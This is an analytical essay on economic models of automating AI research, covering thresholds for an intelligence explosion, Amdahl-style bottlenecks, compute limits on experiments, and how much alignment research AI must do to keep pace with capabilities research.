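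Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so their conclusion is not independent evidence.

### From productivity back to an automated share

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate how much one ECI point adds to research effort, and it brings their threshold close to the one for software research in the four-sector model. If a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, the share of its research budget spent on running AI equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour. This share is the budget version of f. The effect of one ECI point on research effort is then this share multiplied by how much one point raises the log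 of effective AI labour, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3.

Reaching 0.15 therefore requires a spending share of at least about half. At the low end of the range, it requires slightly more than the whole budget, which is impossible. The four-sector model's threshold for software alone is 100%, and much of the difference comes from how the two estimates treat the quality of AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues assume that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds 1% to AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it adds between 1% and 2%, since a more capable model may be worth more than additional copies of the old one.

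The range of half to everything is wide and rests on limited evidence. The 0.15 to 0.3 figure combines two older studies that used different tasks and models, and there are no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI's 100-fold increase implies only that internal coding used at most 1% of its research computing power six months earlier.

### Whether growth accelerates, and when

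Davidson and colleagues set the threshold at the automated share above which AI labour and economic output grow ever faster, reaching infinity at a finite date in their equations. Their model lets investment in chips keep rising, and people may still be doing 87% of the work at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the gain in research productivity above which AI capability accelerates with human staff and computing power fixed. A company whose software loop has a strength of 0.7 would therefore fall short of the second threshold, but could still cross the first if revenue from AI pays for enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in a larger version of their model but don't calibrate it, because it needs five more elasticities.

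Passing the second test once also doesn't guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that process might accelerate for a while, but even if it eventually needed no computation, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills, such as optimising code against a clear measure, than in the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

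How long an explosion takes depends on how far the loop is past the threshold and how fast it started. In the earlier example of a fully automated software field, the equations reached infinity after about nine years at an r of 1.2. They would take 31 years at 1.05 and 146 years at 1.01, although both values are above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that in their own model, an explosion close to the threshold may take many decades.

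Chan and colleagues give a much faster example. They assume full automation of AI research, no bottlenecks, an r of about 1.4 and a first doubling of efficiency in four and a half months. Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Part of this speed comes from a λ of 1.4, meaning that doubling the number of parallel researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with any duplication of effort. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two years.

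The loops also differ in speed. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, but Chan and colleagues note that better chips typically need years of manufacturing and construction. The chip loop, which has the lowest threshold in the table, is therefore one of the slowest. An economy could pass 20% automation in chip research and see little acceleration for years, whereas software research near full automation could speed up within months.

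All of these calculations also assume that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, because more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Past data cover far smaller workforces than automation could create. The article still predicts that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but limits on parallel work could make it arrive later than the standard equations imply.

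## How far can the tasks that stay human hold research back?

The low thresholds in the four-sector model assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ is lower, the work that only people can do limits the whole field. That limit depends on the human-only share of the work, σ, and how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of the argument comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. For research, with f as the automated share and s as the speed-up on automated tasks, his rule is

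speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI now does 90 hours of that work ten times as fast. The AI part takes 9 hours and the human part still takes 10, so the project takes 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3 times.

| Automated share (f) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
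| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does half the work, raising its speed from ten times human speed to infinite speed makes research only 10% faster. When AI does 99% of the work, the same improvement makes research 11 times as fast. The limit in the last column is 1/(1 − f), so it depends only on the share of work people still do. Raising AI's share from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, just as raising it from 50% to 75% does.

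The formula slightly underestimates how fast a laboratory with many projects can work, because it is based on people and AI taking turns. If the staff work on one project while AI works on another, the staff finish their part of a project every 10 hours and AI finishes its part every 9. The laboratory then completes a project every 10 hours, which is already the limit set by the staff's part.

A limit of 10 is too optimistic if automation creates new work for people. If each project needs 5 hours of new checking, the human part rises from 10 hours to 15, and the limit falls to 6.7.

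### A ceiling that depends on substitution

Amdahl's law treats every task as indispensable in a fixed amount. Research is usually more flexible than that. A team that is short of good ideas can run more experiments on mediocre ones and still learn something. Tadepalli uses a model of research tasks in which σ measures this flexibility. AI can do a share f of the tasks, only people can do the rest, and a laboratory with L researchers and AI labour X assigns both so as to get the most research done. Its research input is then

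R = [f^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks toward zero as AI labour grows. What remains is a ceiling:

maximum R = L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0 this is L/(1−f), which is Amdahl's limit. As σ approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound and the ceiling disappears.

| Automated share (f) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
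|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

Each entry gives the research a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour, as a multiple of what its human staff could do alone. The largest entries show that when σ is 0.83 and most tasks are automated, the tasks left to humans barely limit research and the supply of AI labour becomes the constraint, so these entries are not forecasts of how much research a laboratory will do.

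The supply of AI labour also matters well below the ceiling. With σ at 0.61 and 90% of tasks automated, AI labour worth ten times the human staff multiplies research input by 11, and AI labour worth a thousand times the staff multiplies it by about 210, still well short of the ceiling of 370. With 50% of tasks automated, the human tasks limit research much sooner, and the same hundredfold increase in AI labour raises the multiplier only from 4.3 to 5.8. If AI could do 13% of tasks, which is enough for explosive growth in the four-sector model, research input could rise by at most 43% with σ at 0.61.

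Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation) places Amdahl's law at a σ of 0.5 rather than 0 in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The values differ because he takes the harmonic mean of the speeds of all the tasks with the effort on each held fixed, while the ceiling above lets people move from the automated tasks to the others. At a σ of 0.5, moving people this way squares the limit on the speedup, raising it from 10 to 100 when AI does 90% of the work.

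His own model also allows reallocation. In it, a laboratory with a fixed budget spends a third of it on machines of all kinds, which do half the tasks. If σ is 0.5 and the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, infinitely productive AI makes progress 1.44 times as fast. Progress cannot become ten times as fast until machines take over slightly more than half of the tasks people still do. If they take over 60% of those tasks, machines must also become about 100 times as productive to reach a tenfold acceleration. If they take over 80%, machines must become about ten times as productive.

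According to Tadepalli, no one has estimated σ for AI research, meaning how well AI research labour substitutes for human researchers across tasks. He uses 0.61, a value from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. It ultimately comes from studies of how capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found σ below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. But the study measured how results changed with the people on a project, and people may combine with machines differently from how they combine with one another.

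Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that σ is below 1 for the tasks that computers left to economists, but it has little bearing on a technology that might take over those tasks too.

### Capability and efficiency

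Tadepalli first objects that standard growth models add all research labour into one quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Separating research into tasks avoids this problem, because more copies of an AI don't help with a task it can't do.

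AI progress feeds back into research through two channels. *Capability* is the share of tasks AI can do, which is our f. *Efficiency* is how much research output a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Unusually, an AI that gets better at a task it can already do counts as more efficient, not more capable, even if its judgement about what to research surpasses the best human's.

Staff and computing power stay fixed in the model. Each 1% improvement in AI technology raises AI labour by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. Progress in the long run accelerates only if two conditions hold together:

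λη > β  and  λμ > (1−σ)β

The first is the earlier rule for full automation. The second requires that the ceiling also rise fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of ideas. The factor 1 − σ appears because a higher σ makes the ceiling rise faster for the same shrinkage of the human-only share.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI gets much better at the tasks it can already do, while the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Suppose it has 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 900. Its research input can never exceed that of 1,000 researchers, a limit it reaches once AI can do 90% of the tasks. Automating the remaining 10% would add nothing, because there would be no spare AI labour to do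 them.

In this model, the human-only share of research, 1 − f, keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate forever. So f has no critical value, and the outcome depends on how fast 1 − f falls.

### From time horizons to an automated share

Nobody has published a list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the speed of automation from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours that people spend on those shorter tasks.

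How f changes also depends on how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail, to METR's tasks. Above four hours, the fraction of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), and the best fit has k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half the work, three doublings would raise f from 50% to 80%, 92%, and then 97%.

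The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs. He excludes the growth from larger runs because the model holds computing power fixed. On these figures, better software alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year.

The staff of leading AI companies, which he uses to measure research input, grew about 2.4-fold a year over roughly the same period. With σ at 0.61, the human-only share must therefore shrink by at least 29% a year to meet the second condition. If σ were 0, it would have to shrink by at least 58% a year, so a yearly decline of 69% would still be enough.

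Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns, which must exceed 1. The capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research input divides the human-only share by about 2.5, which raises the ceiling 11-fold, although a twofold rise would be enough. The efficiency returns are 1.07, so the same doubling makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required factor of two. On the central estimates, then, research is limited by the supply of AI labour, not by the tasks that stay human.

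I put less weight on the 3.45 than on the 1.07, even though the 3.45 is further from the threshold. The fit for k uses only the 15 tasks longer than four hours for which METR has measured human times, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead lowers k to 0.52. That change alone would cut the capability returns to about 1.4, as would setting σ to 0 alone. Making both changes lowers them to 0.5, which clearly fails the condition.

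Ordering tasks by length is the larger assumption. METR's tasks have clearly defined scope and automatic scoring, whereas some of the hardest parts of research are short. Deciding whether a surprising result is real might take a researcher twenty minutes, and a model that completes two-day programming tasks might still be bad at it. Suppose 2% of research hours consist of short tasks that AI cannot do, however long its time horizon. Then f cannot rise above 98%, and lasting acceleration is impossible for any σ below 1. The ceiling on research output might still be so high that a field could accelerate for a long time before reaching it. With σ at 0, the ceiling would be 50 times what the staff could produce alone, and with σ at 0.61, about 23,000 times.

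The simulated share of 49% quoted earlier comes from varying all these inputs at once.

| Outcome | Share of simulated draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Capability returns exceed 1 in 85% of draws, but their 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The 49% is the share of draws in which the conditions hold when the inputs follow distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are noisy and mostly describe past AI development, so even someone who accepted the model literally could not get a precise probability from them.

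Learning the exact value of σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, although σ has a large effect on the ceiling. This is because σ enters only the capability condition, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws.

### Weak links and the speed of automation

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti describe much slower progress in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call tasks with a σ below 1 "weak links", because unlimited output on most of them still gives only a finite total. They first use this idea to explain past growth. In US data, the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than everything else combined, including the productivity of workers. Automating a task helps because it moves the task from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They calculate that if no more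 tasks had been automated after 1950, almost all of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with continued improvement in the machines doing the tasks already automated.

They then simulate the future as automation spreads through both ordinary production and research. Growth accelerates, eventually reaching at least 5% a year in every scenario. But output per person is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060.

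Whether machines ever take over the last human tasks hardly affects these figures. In one scenario, all income eventually goes to machines and output becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, people permanently keep a small set of tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. The two paths are very similar for the first 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti label their paper very preliminary, mostly because they asked ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated. They also calibrate the model to the history of automation in whole industries, where automating a task often meant building and installing physical machines, which AI research needs less of. The simulation is a reasonable guide to what happens if AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, but it doesn't rule out AI automating research much faster.

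Davidson and colleagues reach a general form of this reply, that fast enough automation offsets bottlenecks. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth if machines eventually take over every task. Both agree that a fixed set of human tasks limits growth and that the limit weakens as machines take over more of those tasks, but they differ on how fast the set shrinks.

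Suppose two laboratories have each automated half their work and have a σ of 0.5, so neither can produce more than four times what its staff could alone. In the first laboratory, the share of work that only humans can do halves every year.

| Year | Human-only share, first laboratory | Ceiling | Human-only share, second laboratory | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 25% | 16 | 40% | 6.3 |
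| 2 | 12.5% | 64 | 35% | 8.2 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 256 | 32.5% | 9.5 |

The second laboratory also automates more work every year, but each year's gain is half the previous year's. Its human-only share never falls below 30%, and its ceiling never rises above about 11. No one could have told the two laboratories apart from a single measurement of f at the start.

The evidence on which laboratory is more realistic is mixed. Tadepalli's figures resemble the first, but the constant proportional decline follows from his assumptions of a Pareto tail and a steadily growing horizon. *Data-Driven Automation* is closer to the second because its automation slows. That would fit a field in which AI first learns the tasks with plentiful examples and the tasks that remain have few records. The past growth of time horizons supports the faster path for programming and similar work. We have almost no measurements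 of how quickly AI is automating tasks whose success is hard to score.

### Experiments as a second bottleneck

Even if AI did every task that people now do, testing research ideas would still require training and running models. Tadepalli leaves the computing power for experiments out of his model but calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of the models it released.

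Whether scarce computing power limits automated research depends on another elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. More labour might make up for the shortage if researchers designed experiments more carefully and dropped bad ideas before testing them, but it might not if every promising idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power.

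Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a company that minimises its costs will use more computing power per researcher as computing power gets cheaper relative to salaries, and that the elasticity, σ, is the strength of this response. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power replace each other easily.

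Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. AI companies want to know what works in their largest models, so an experiment may have to be close to that size to be informative. To get this number, Whitfill and Wu divided the company's research computing power by the computing power used to train its models. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value that would mean no substitution at all.

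The results differ so much because the price of the input fell by one measure and rose by the other. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to a salary, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on computation. That means they were replacing other things with it, so σ is above 1. But the largest models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a salary. Spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive suggests that the companies could not do without it, so σ is below 1.

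The data are too weak to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change in the true ratio over time could distort both estimates. The problem is worse for the second version, as they acknowledge, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The fixed ratio also puts training computing power on both sides of the equation they fit, so that version's very close fit is weak evidence for it.

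The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but only the second is below 1, where a bottleneck exists. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A fixed supply of computing power could hold back even fully automated research, depending on σ. If σ is above 1, then as before, returns to research (r) must exceed 1 for full automation to cause an explosion. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion with fixed computing power requires growth to speed up even when research input is constant (β below 0). Human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

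Tadepalli cites a figure of about two thirds for computing power's share of research spending. If companies currently divide their budgets to minimise costs, and computing power then stays fixed, unlimited labour could make research input at most 1.5 times as large with σ at 0.5, 1.9 times with σ at 0.61 and about 7 times with σ at 0.83. This σ, between labour and computing power, need not equal the one between research tasks. But if it is near 0.5, a lack of computing power for experiments would hold back a laboratory long before a 10% share of human-only tasks did.

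In practice the supply of computing power grows, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total for AI chips rises about 3.3-fold a year. This helps if research depends on the absolute amount of computation, but not if experiments have to keep up with the largest models and those models grow just as fast. Better algorithms don't help in that case either, because they increase the effective budget for experiments and the effective size of the frontier model by the same proportion.

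Smaller experiments could get around the problem. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will work in a large model from a test one thousandth of the size, the same computing power can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model but hold the benefit constant, which assumes AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests. If AI became better at this, its labour would replace computing power, even though the companies' past spending shows no sign that it can.

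## What automated share would alignment research need?

Nobody appears to have published a calibrated estimate of how much alignment research AI would have to do for the field to keep pace. Growth economists have asked how much society should spend on alignment research (e.g. Growiec and Prettner, 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)*), but not how much of it AI must do. We can derive a condition for keeping pace from the models in the previous sections, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured, so it can't give a single number. It does show that if σ is below 1 and capabilities research keeps growing, any fixed share below 100% is eventually too low.

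### The nearest published numbers

The closest model is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). In it, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less likely to escape human control. In the main scenario, safety research gets 5% of the computing power, and each month of it reduces later risk by 8.3%. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, fitted the 8.3% to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and points out that nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes.

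The 5% is a share of computing power, not of work. A company could spend 5% of its computing power on safety and have AI do a tenth of the safety research, or nine tenths. The model doesn't include human researchers, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. Public commitments and proposals also set resources for safety research without specifying how much of it AI would do. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), cites OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

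Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power it gets, not the amount, which matters a great deal for pace. Over the scenario's 18 months, the company's computing power grows eightfold and its capabilities research becomes 28 times as fast, while a constant 5% share for safety keeps removing the same 8.3% a month. In effect, all the extra computing power and better AI only just offset the rising difficulty of safety research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research. Gan regards this as a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

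The closest thing to an estimate of the automated share comes from applying Amdahl's law to a remark by Jan Leike. In his 2023 AXRP interview, he said that automated alignment researchers could do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even 1,000 years a week is 52,000 times the normal pace. A fixed staff can reach that speed only if AI does more than 99.998% of the work, which leaves people less than three seconds of work for every 40 hours the research used to take.

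The figure is less extreme if Leike meant the work of one researcher for 1,000 years. A staff of 100 does 100 researcher-weeks every week, so it would have to become 520 times as productive, which requires an automated share of 99.8%. With some flexibility between tasks (σ at 0.5), even the full 52,000-fold increase requires only 99.6%. But Leike was describing what automated researchers might achieve, and nobody has shown that alignment needs a thousand years of work a week. We have to compare alignment with capabilities research to find out what it needs.

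### Why the 13% threshold does not carry over

In the four-sector model of Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive when AI does 13% of the work in every sector. This threshold can't be assumed to apply to alignment research, because it marks the point where a loop feeds itself. Software research belongs to such a loop because it adds to the supply of AI labour.

Alignment research mostly lacks this return path, since knowing how to check a model's goals does not by itself let a company run more copies of the model. If alignment research were a fifth sector in the four-sector model, its term in the sum would be zero even if AI did all of the research. So alignment research could not sustain its own growth at any automated share. It could still become very fast, as long as the other sectors kept supplying it with labour.

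The automated share that alignment research needs therefore depends on the share in capabilities research. This holds even under the weighted product behind the 13%, where research input grows in proportion to X^f if staff is fixed. If AI labour grows equally fast in both fields and alignment input has to grow as fast as capabilities input, alignment research needs the same automated share as capabilities research, whether that is 13% or 95%.

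The 13% is also the point where the trouble would start. Once an economy crossed it, AI labour would grow without limit, but an alignment field that was 13% automated could still gain no more than the 43% calculated earlier for a σ of 0.61.

The exception is when a developer refuses to use any system beyond its safety range. Alignment knowledge then determines how much AI labour the developer can use, so alignment research does get a loop of its own. Under the weighted product, 1% more usable AI labour raises alignment knowledge by f · r%, where r is the returns to alignment research. This extends the safety range by f · r/θ%. The loop sustains itself if f exceeds θ/r, which is 83% if θ is 1 and r is 1.2. If θ is 1.5 and r is still 1.2, no share is high enough. Whatever the share, the developer's restraint guarantees that alignment keeps pace, which makes this case easier than that of a developer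 that doesn't wait. The threshold only determines whether safe progress speeds up or slows down.

### How fast alignment input has to grow

The condition derived here combines the Jones equation with the ceiling from Tadepalli's task model. No published source gives this condition. Keeping pace means that alignment knowledge grows by at least θ% for each 1% growth in capability, so a field that starts with just enough knowledge always has enough.

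In the long run, a technology grows r times as fast as its research input. Writing r_cap and r_align for the returns to the two kinds of research, we have

growth of capability = r_cap × growth of capabilities input

growth of alignment knowledge = r_align × growth of alignment input

Alignment knowledge has to grow θ times as fast as capability, so

growth of alignment input ≥ q × growth of capabilities input, where q = θ · r_cap / r_align

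If capabilities input grows M-fold over some period, alignment input must therefore grow M^q-fold. For example, with the invented values θ = 1.5, r_cap = 1.2 and r_align = 0.9, q is 2, so a fourfold increase in capabilities input requires 16 times as much alignment input.

The value of q doesn't depend on the unit of alignment knowledge. Earlier, squaring the measure of chip density doubled r without any change in the chips. Squaring the index of alignment knowledge would double r_align in the same way, but it would also double θ, so q would stay the same. The same is true of the measure of capability. So q is meaningful even though the lack of an agreed unit makes "equal growth" hard to define. It is the percentage by which alignment input must grow for each 1% growth in capabilities input, and its size depends on how quickly returns diminish in alignment research, which is a separate question.

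### The smallest share that could be enough

A fixed alignment staff can increase its research input only with the help of AI. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour raises the input to at most (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the staff could do alone. This must be at least M^q, which gives

f ≥ 1 − M^(−q(1−σ))

The table shows the result when q is 1, which means alignment input has to grow as fast as capabilities input. M is the growth in capabilities input from every source, including new staff, since the time when people did all the alignment research.

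| Growth in capabilities input (M) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 29% | 24% | 11% |
| 4-fold | 75% | 50% | 42% | 21% |
| 10-fold | 90% | 68% | 59% | 32% |
| 100-fold | 99% | 90% | 83% | 54% |

For the same tenfold growth, the required share ranges from 32% to 90% depending only on σ, which no one has measured for alignment research. The value of q matters about as much. With σ at 0.5 and the same growth, the share is 44% if q is 0.5 and 82% if q is 1.5.

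The same formula gives the automated share needed for any other speed-up. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, an Alignment Forum post, gives a more than threefold speed-up as an example of AI contributing significantly to alignment. A threefold speed-up requires an automated share of at least 67% if σ is 0, 42% if it is 0.5 and 35% if it is 0.61.

All these figures are minimums, because they assume unlimited AI labour. If alignment input has to grow tenfold and σ is 0.5, the table gives a required share of 68%. That share rises only to 69% if AI labour is worth 100 times the human staff, but to 73% at 20 times, 82% at ten times and 90% at nine times. Below nine times, no share is enough, because people and AI together provide less than ten times the labour of the human staff alone. The requirement is higher still if automation creates new checking work for people or if experiments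 run short of computing power.

Hiring lowers the share of alignment research that must be automated. If the alignment staff doubles while capabilities input grows fourfold, AI only has to double what the larger staff can do, and the required share with σ at 0 falls from 75% to 50%. A field that starts with a margin of unused knowledge can also automate less than these shares for a while without falling behind.

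Since M is hard to observe, it would be useful to state the requirement in terms of how automated capabilities research is. If its staff is also fixed and AI labour is abundant there too, its own ceiling gives M, and the condition becomes

1 − f_align ≤ (1 − f_cap)^(q(1−σ_align)/(1−σ_cap))

If q is 1 and σ is the same in both fields, this means that alignment research must be at least as automated as capabilities research. If alignment tasks substitute for one another less easily than capabilities tasks do, equal automation is not enough. For example, if AI does 90% of capabilities research, where σ is 0.61, it must do 95% of alignment research if σ there is 0.5, and 99.7% if σ there is 0. These figures overstate the need whenever a shortage of AI labour keeps capabilities research well below its ceiling, as it does on Tadepalli's central estimates. But they show why a company could report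 the same automated share for both fields while alignment fell behind.

### Why the speed of automation matters more than the share

If σ is below 1 and the automated share stays fixed, alignment research has a fixed ceiling. Capabilities input can keep rising if AI keeps taking over more of that work or companies keep hiring. If it does, alignment research will eventually be unable to keep up, and a higher fixed share only delays this.

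The length of the delay depends on whether capabilities research is accelerating. In the table, capabilities input either keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, like the staff of leading AI companies, or starts at that rate, with the growth rate doubling every year. In both cases, the alignment staff is fixed, AI labour is unlimited, q is 1 and σ is 0.5.

| Fixed automated share of alignment research | Maximum speed-up | Years until it is too low, steady growth | Years until it is too low, accelerating growth |
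|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 100 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 16.1 | 3.6 |

Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% adds more than five years if growth is steady, but only ten months if growth is accelerating. In the accelerating case, going on to 99.9% adds only another six months. These durations are illustrative, but the pattern would be similar for any growth that keeps speeding up.

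To keep up indefinitely, alignment research has to keep automating. Each time capabilities input doubles, the human-only share of alignment research must fall by a fixed proportion that depends on σ. The first row of the earlier table gives this cut as 50% when σ is 0, 29% when it is 0.5 and 24% when it is 0.61. Alignment research has one doubling time to make each cut, whether that is ten months or ten weeks.

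This makes the current share a weak guide to whether alignment research will keep pace. In the earlier comparison of two laboratories that both start at 50%, one halves its human-only share every year, and the other never gets that share below 30%. With q at 1 and σ at 0.5, the first could match capabilities input that grew fourfold every year, while the second could match at most an 11-fold increase in total.

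The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe relies on an automated share that changes over time, and the condition above shows how fast it must change for given values of σ and q.

Another argument for optimism is that spending a constant share of resources on alignment could be enough, because the AI labour it pays for becomes more powerful as alignment gets harder. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a company that always spends 5% of its resources this way. The argument leaves out the automated share, and it works only if the more powerful AI also takes over more kinds of alignment task. If AI is limited to half the tasks and σ is 0.5, raising AI labour from 10 times the alignment staff to 1,000 times raises alignment input by only about 10%.

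A lot depends on whether better AI automates alignment research about as quickly as it automates capabilities research. For capabilities research, Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research input cuts the human-only share by about 60%. If alignment research were automated that quickly, it would meet the condition in every column of the table. It would still meet the condition at less than a third of that rate if σ is 0.61, but would need about three quarters of that rate if σ is 0.

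This slack depends heavily on where the fit to METR's task lengths starts. Starting it at one hour instead of four reduces the cut from 60% to about 31%. Alignment research would then need almost three quarters of the capabilities rate if σ is 0.61, and even the full rate would be too slow if σ is 0. Chan and colleagues expect that automation can speed up both fields, but warn that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

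*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* predicts that AI will become helpful for alignment at around the same time as it gets better at capabilities research. If that's right, the two fields will start automating together, but the share of work that only humans can do might not shrink at a similar rate in both. One field could automate its coding as early as the other and still be left with a larger share of work that AI can't do.

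*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, rejects the premise that alignment research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable. It argues, without measuring the effect, that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If it is right, better models alone would do little to shrink the human-only share or to make use of the labour they supply. That would be a serious problem for the researchers and forecasters it criticises, who expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If capabilities input grew tenfold during such a period and q were 1, alignment's human-only share would have to fall in the same period by 59% with σ at 0.61 and by 90% with σ at 0, which is faster than most institutions reorganise their work.

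### What happens when growth is not steady

The formula assumes that technology grows r times as fast as research input, which is true only after growth has been steady for some time. Tadepalli makes the same assumption to estimate returns from a past period when the number of researchers was growing. He notes that with staff and computing power fixed, steady growth is possible only in the borderline case between acceleration and slowdown. So the assumption behind M^q fails during a self-sustaining acceleration, when the answer matters most.

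The direction of the error follows from the Jones equation. Suppose alignment research is just keeping pace, both fields have a λ of 1, and capabilities input suddenly increases tenfold. Capability immediately grows ten times as fast, and so does the alignment knowledge it requires, whatever the value of θ. Alignment input must therefore also increase tenfold immediately. Diminishing returns, which account for the rest of q, take effect only as the two stocks of knowledge build up, and the required increase then moves from tenfold toward 10^q.

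| q | Increase the formula gives | Share it gives (σ = 0.5) | Increase needed at first | Share needed at first (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 44% | 10-fold | 68% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 68% | 10-fold | 68% |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | 82% | 10-fold | 68% |

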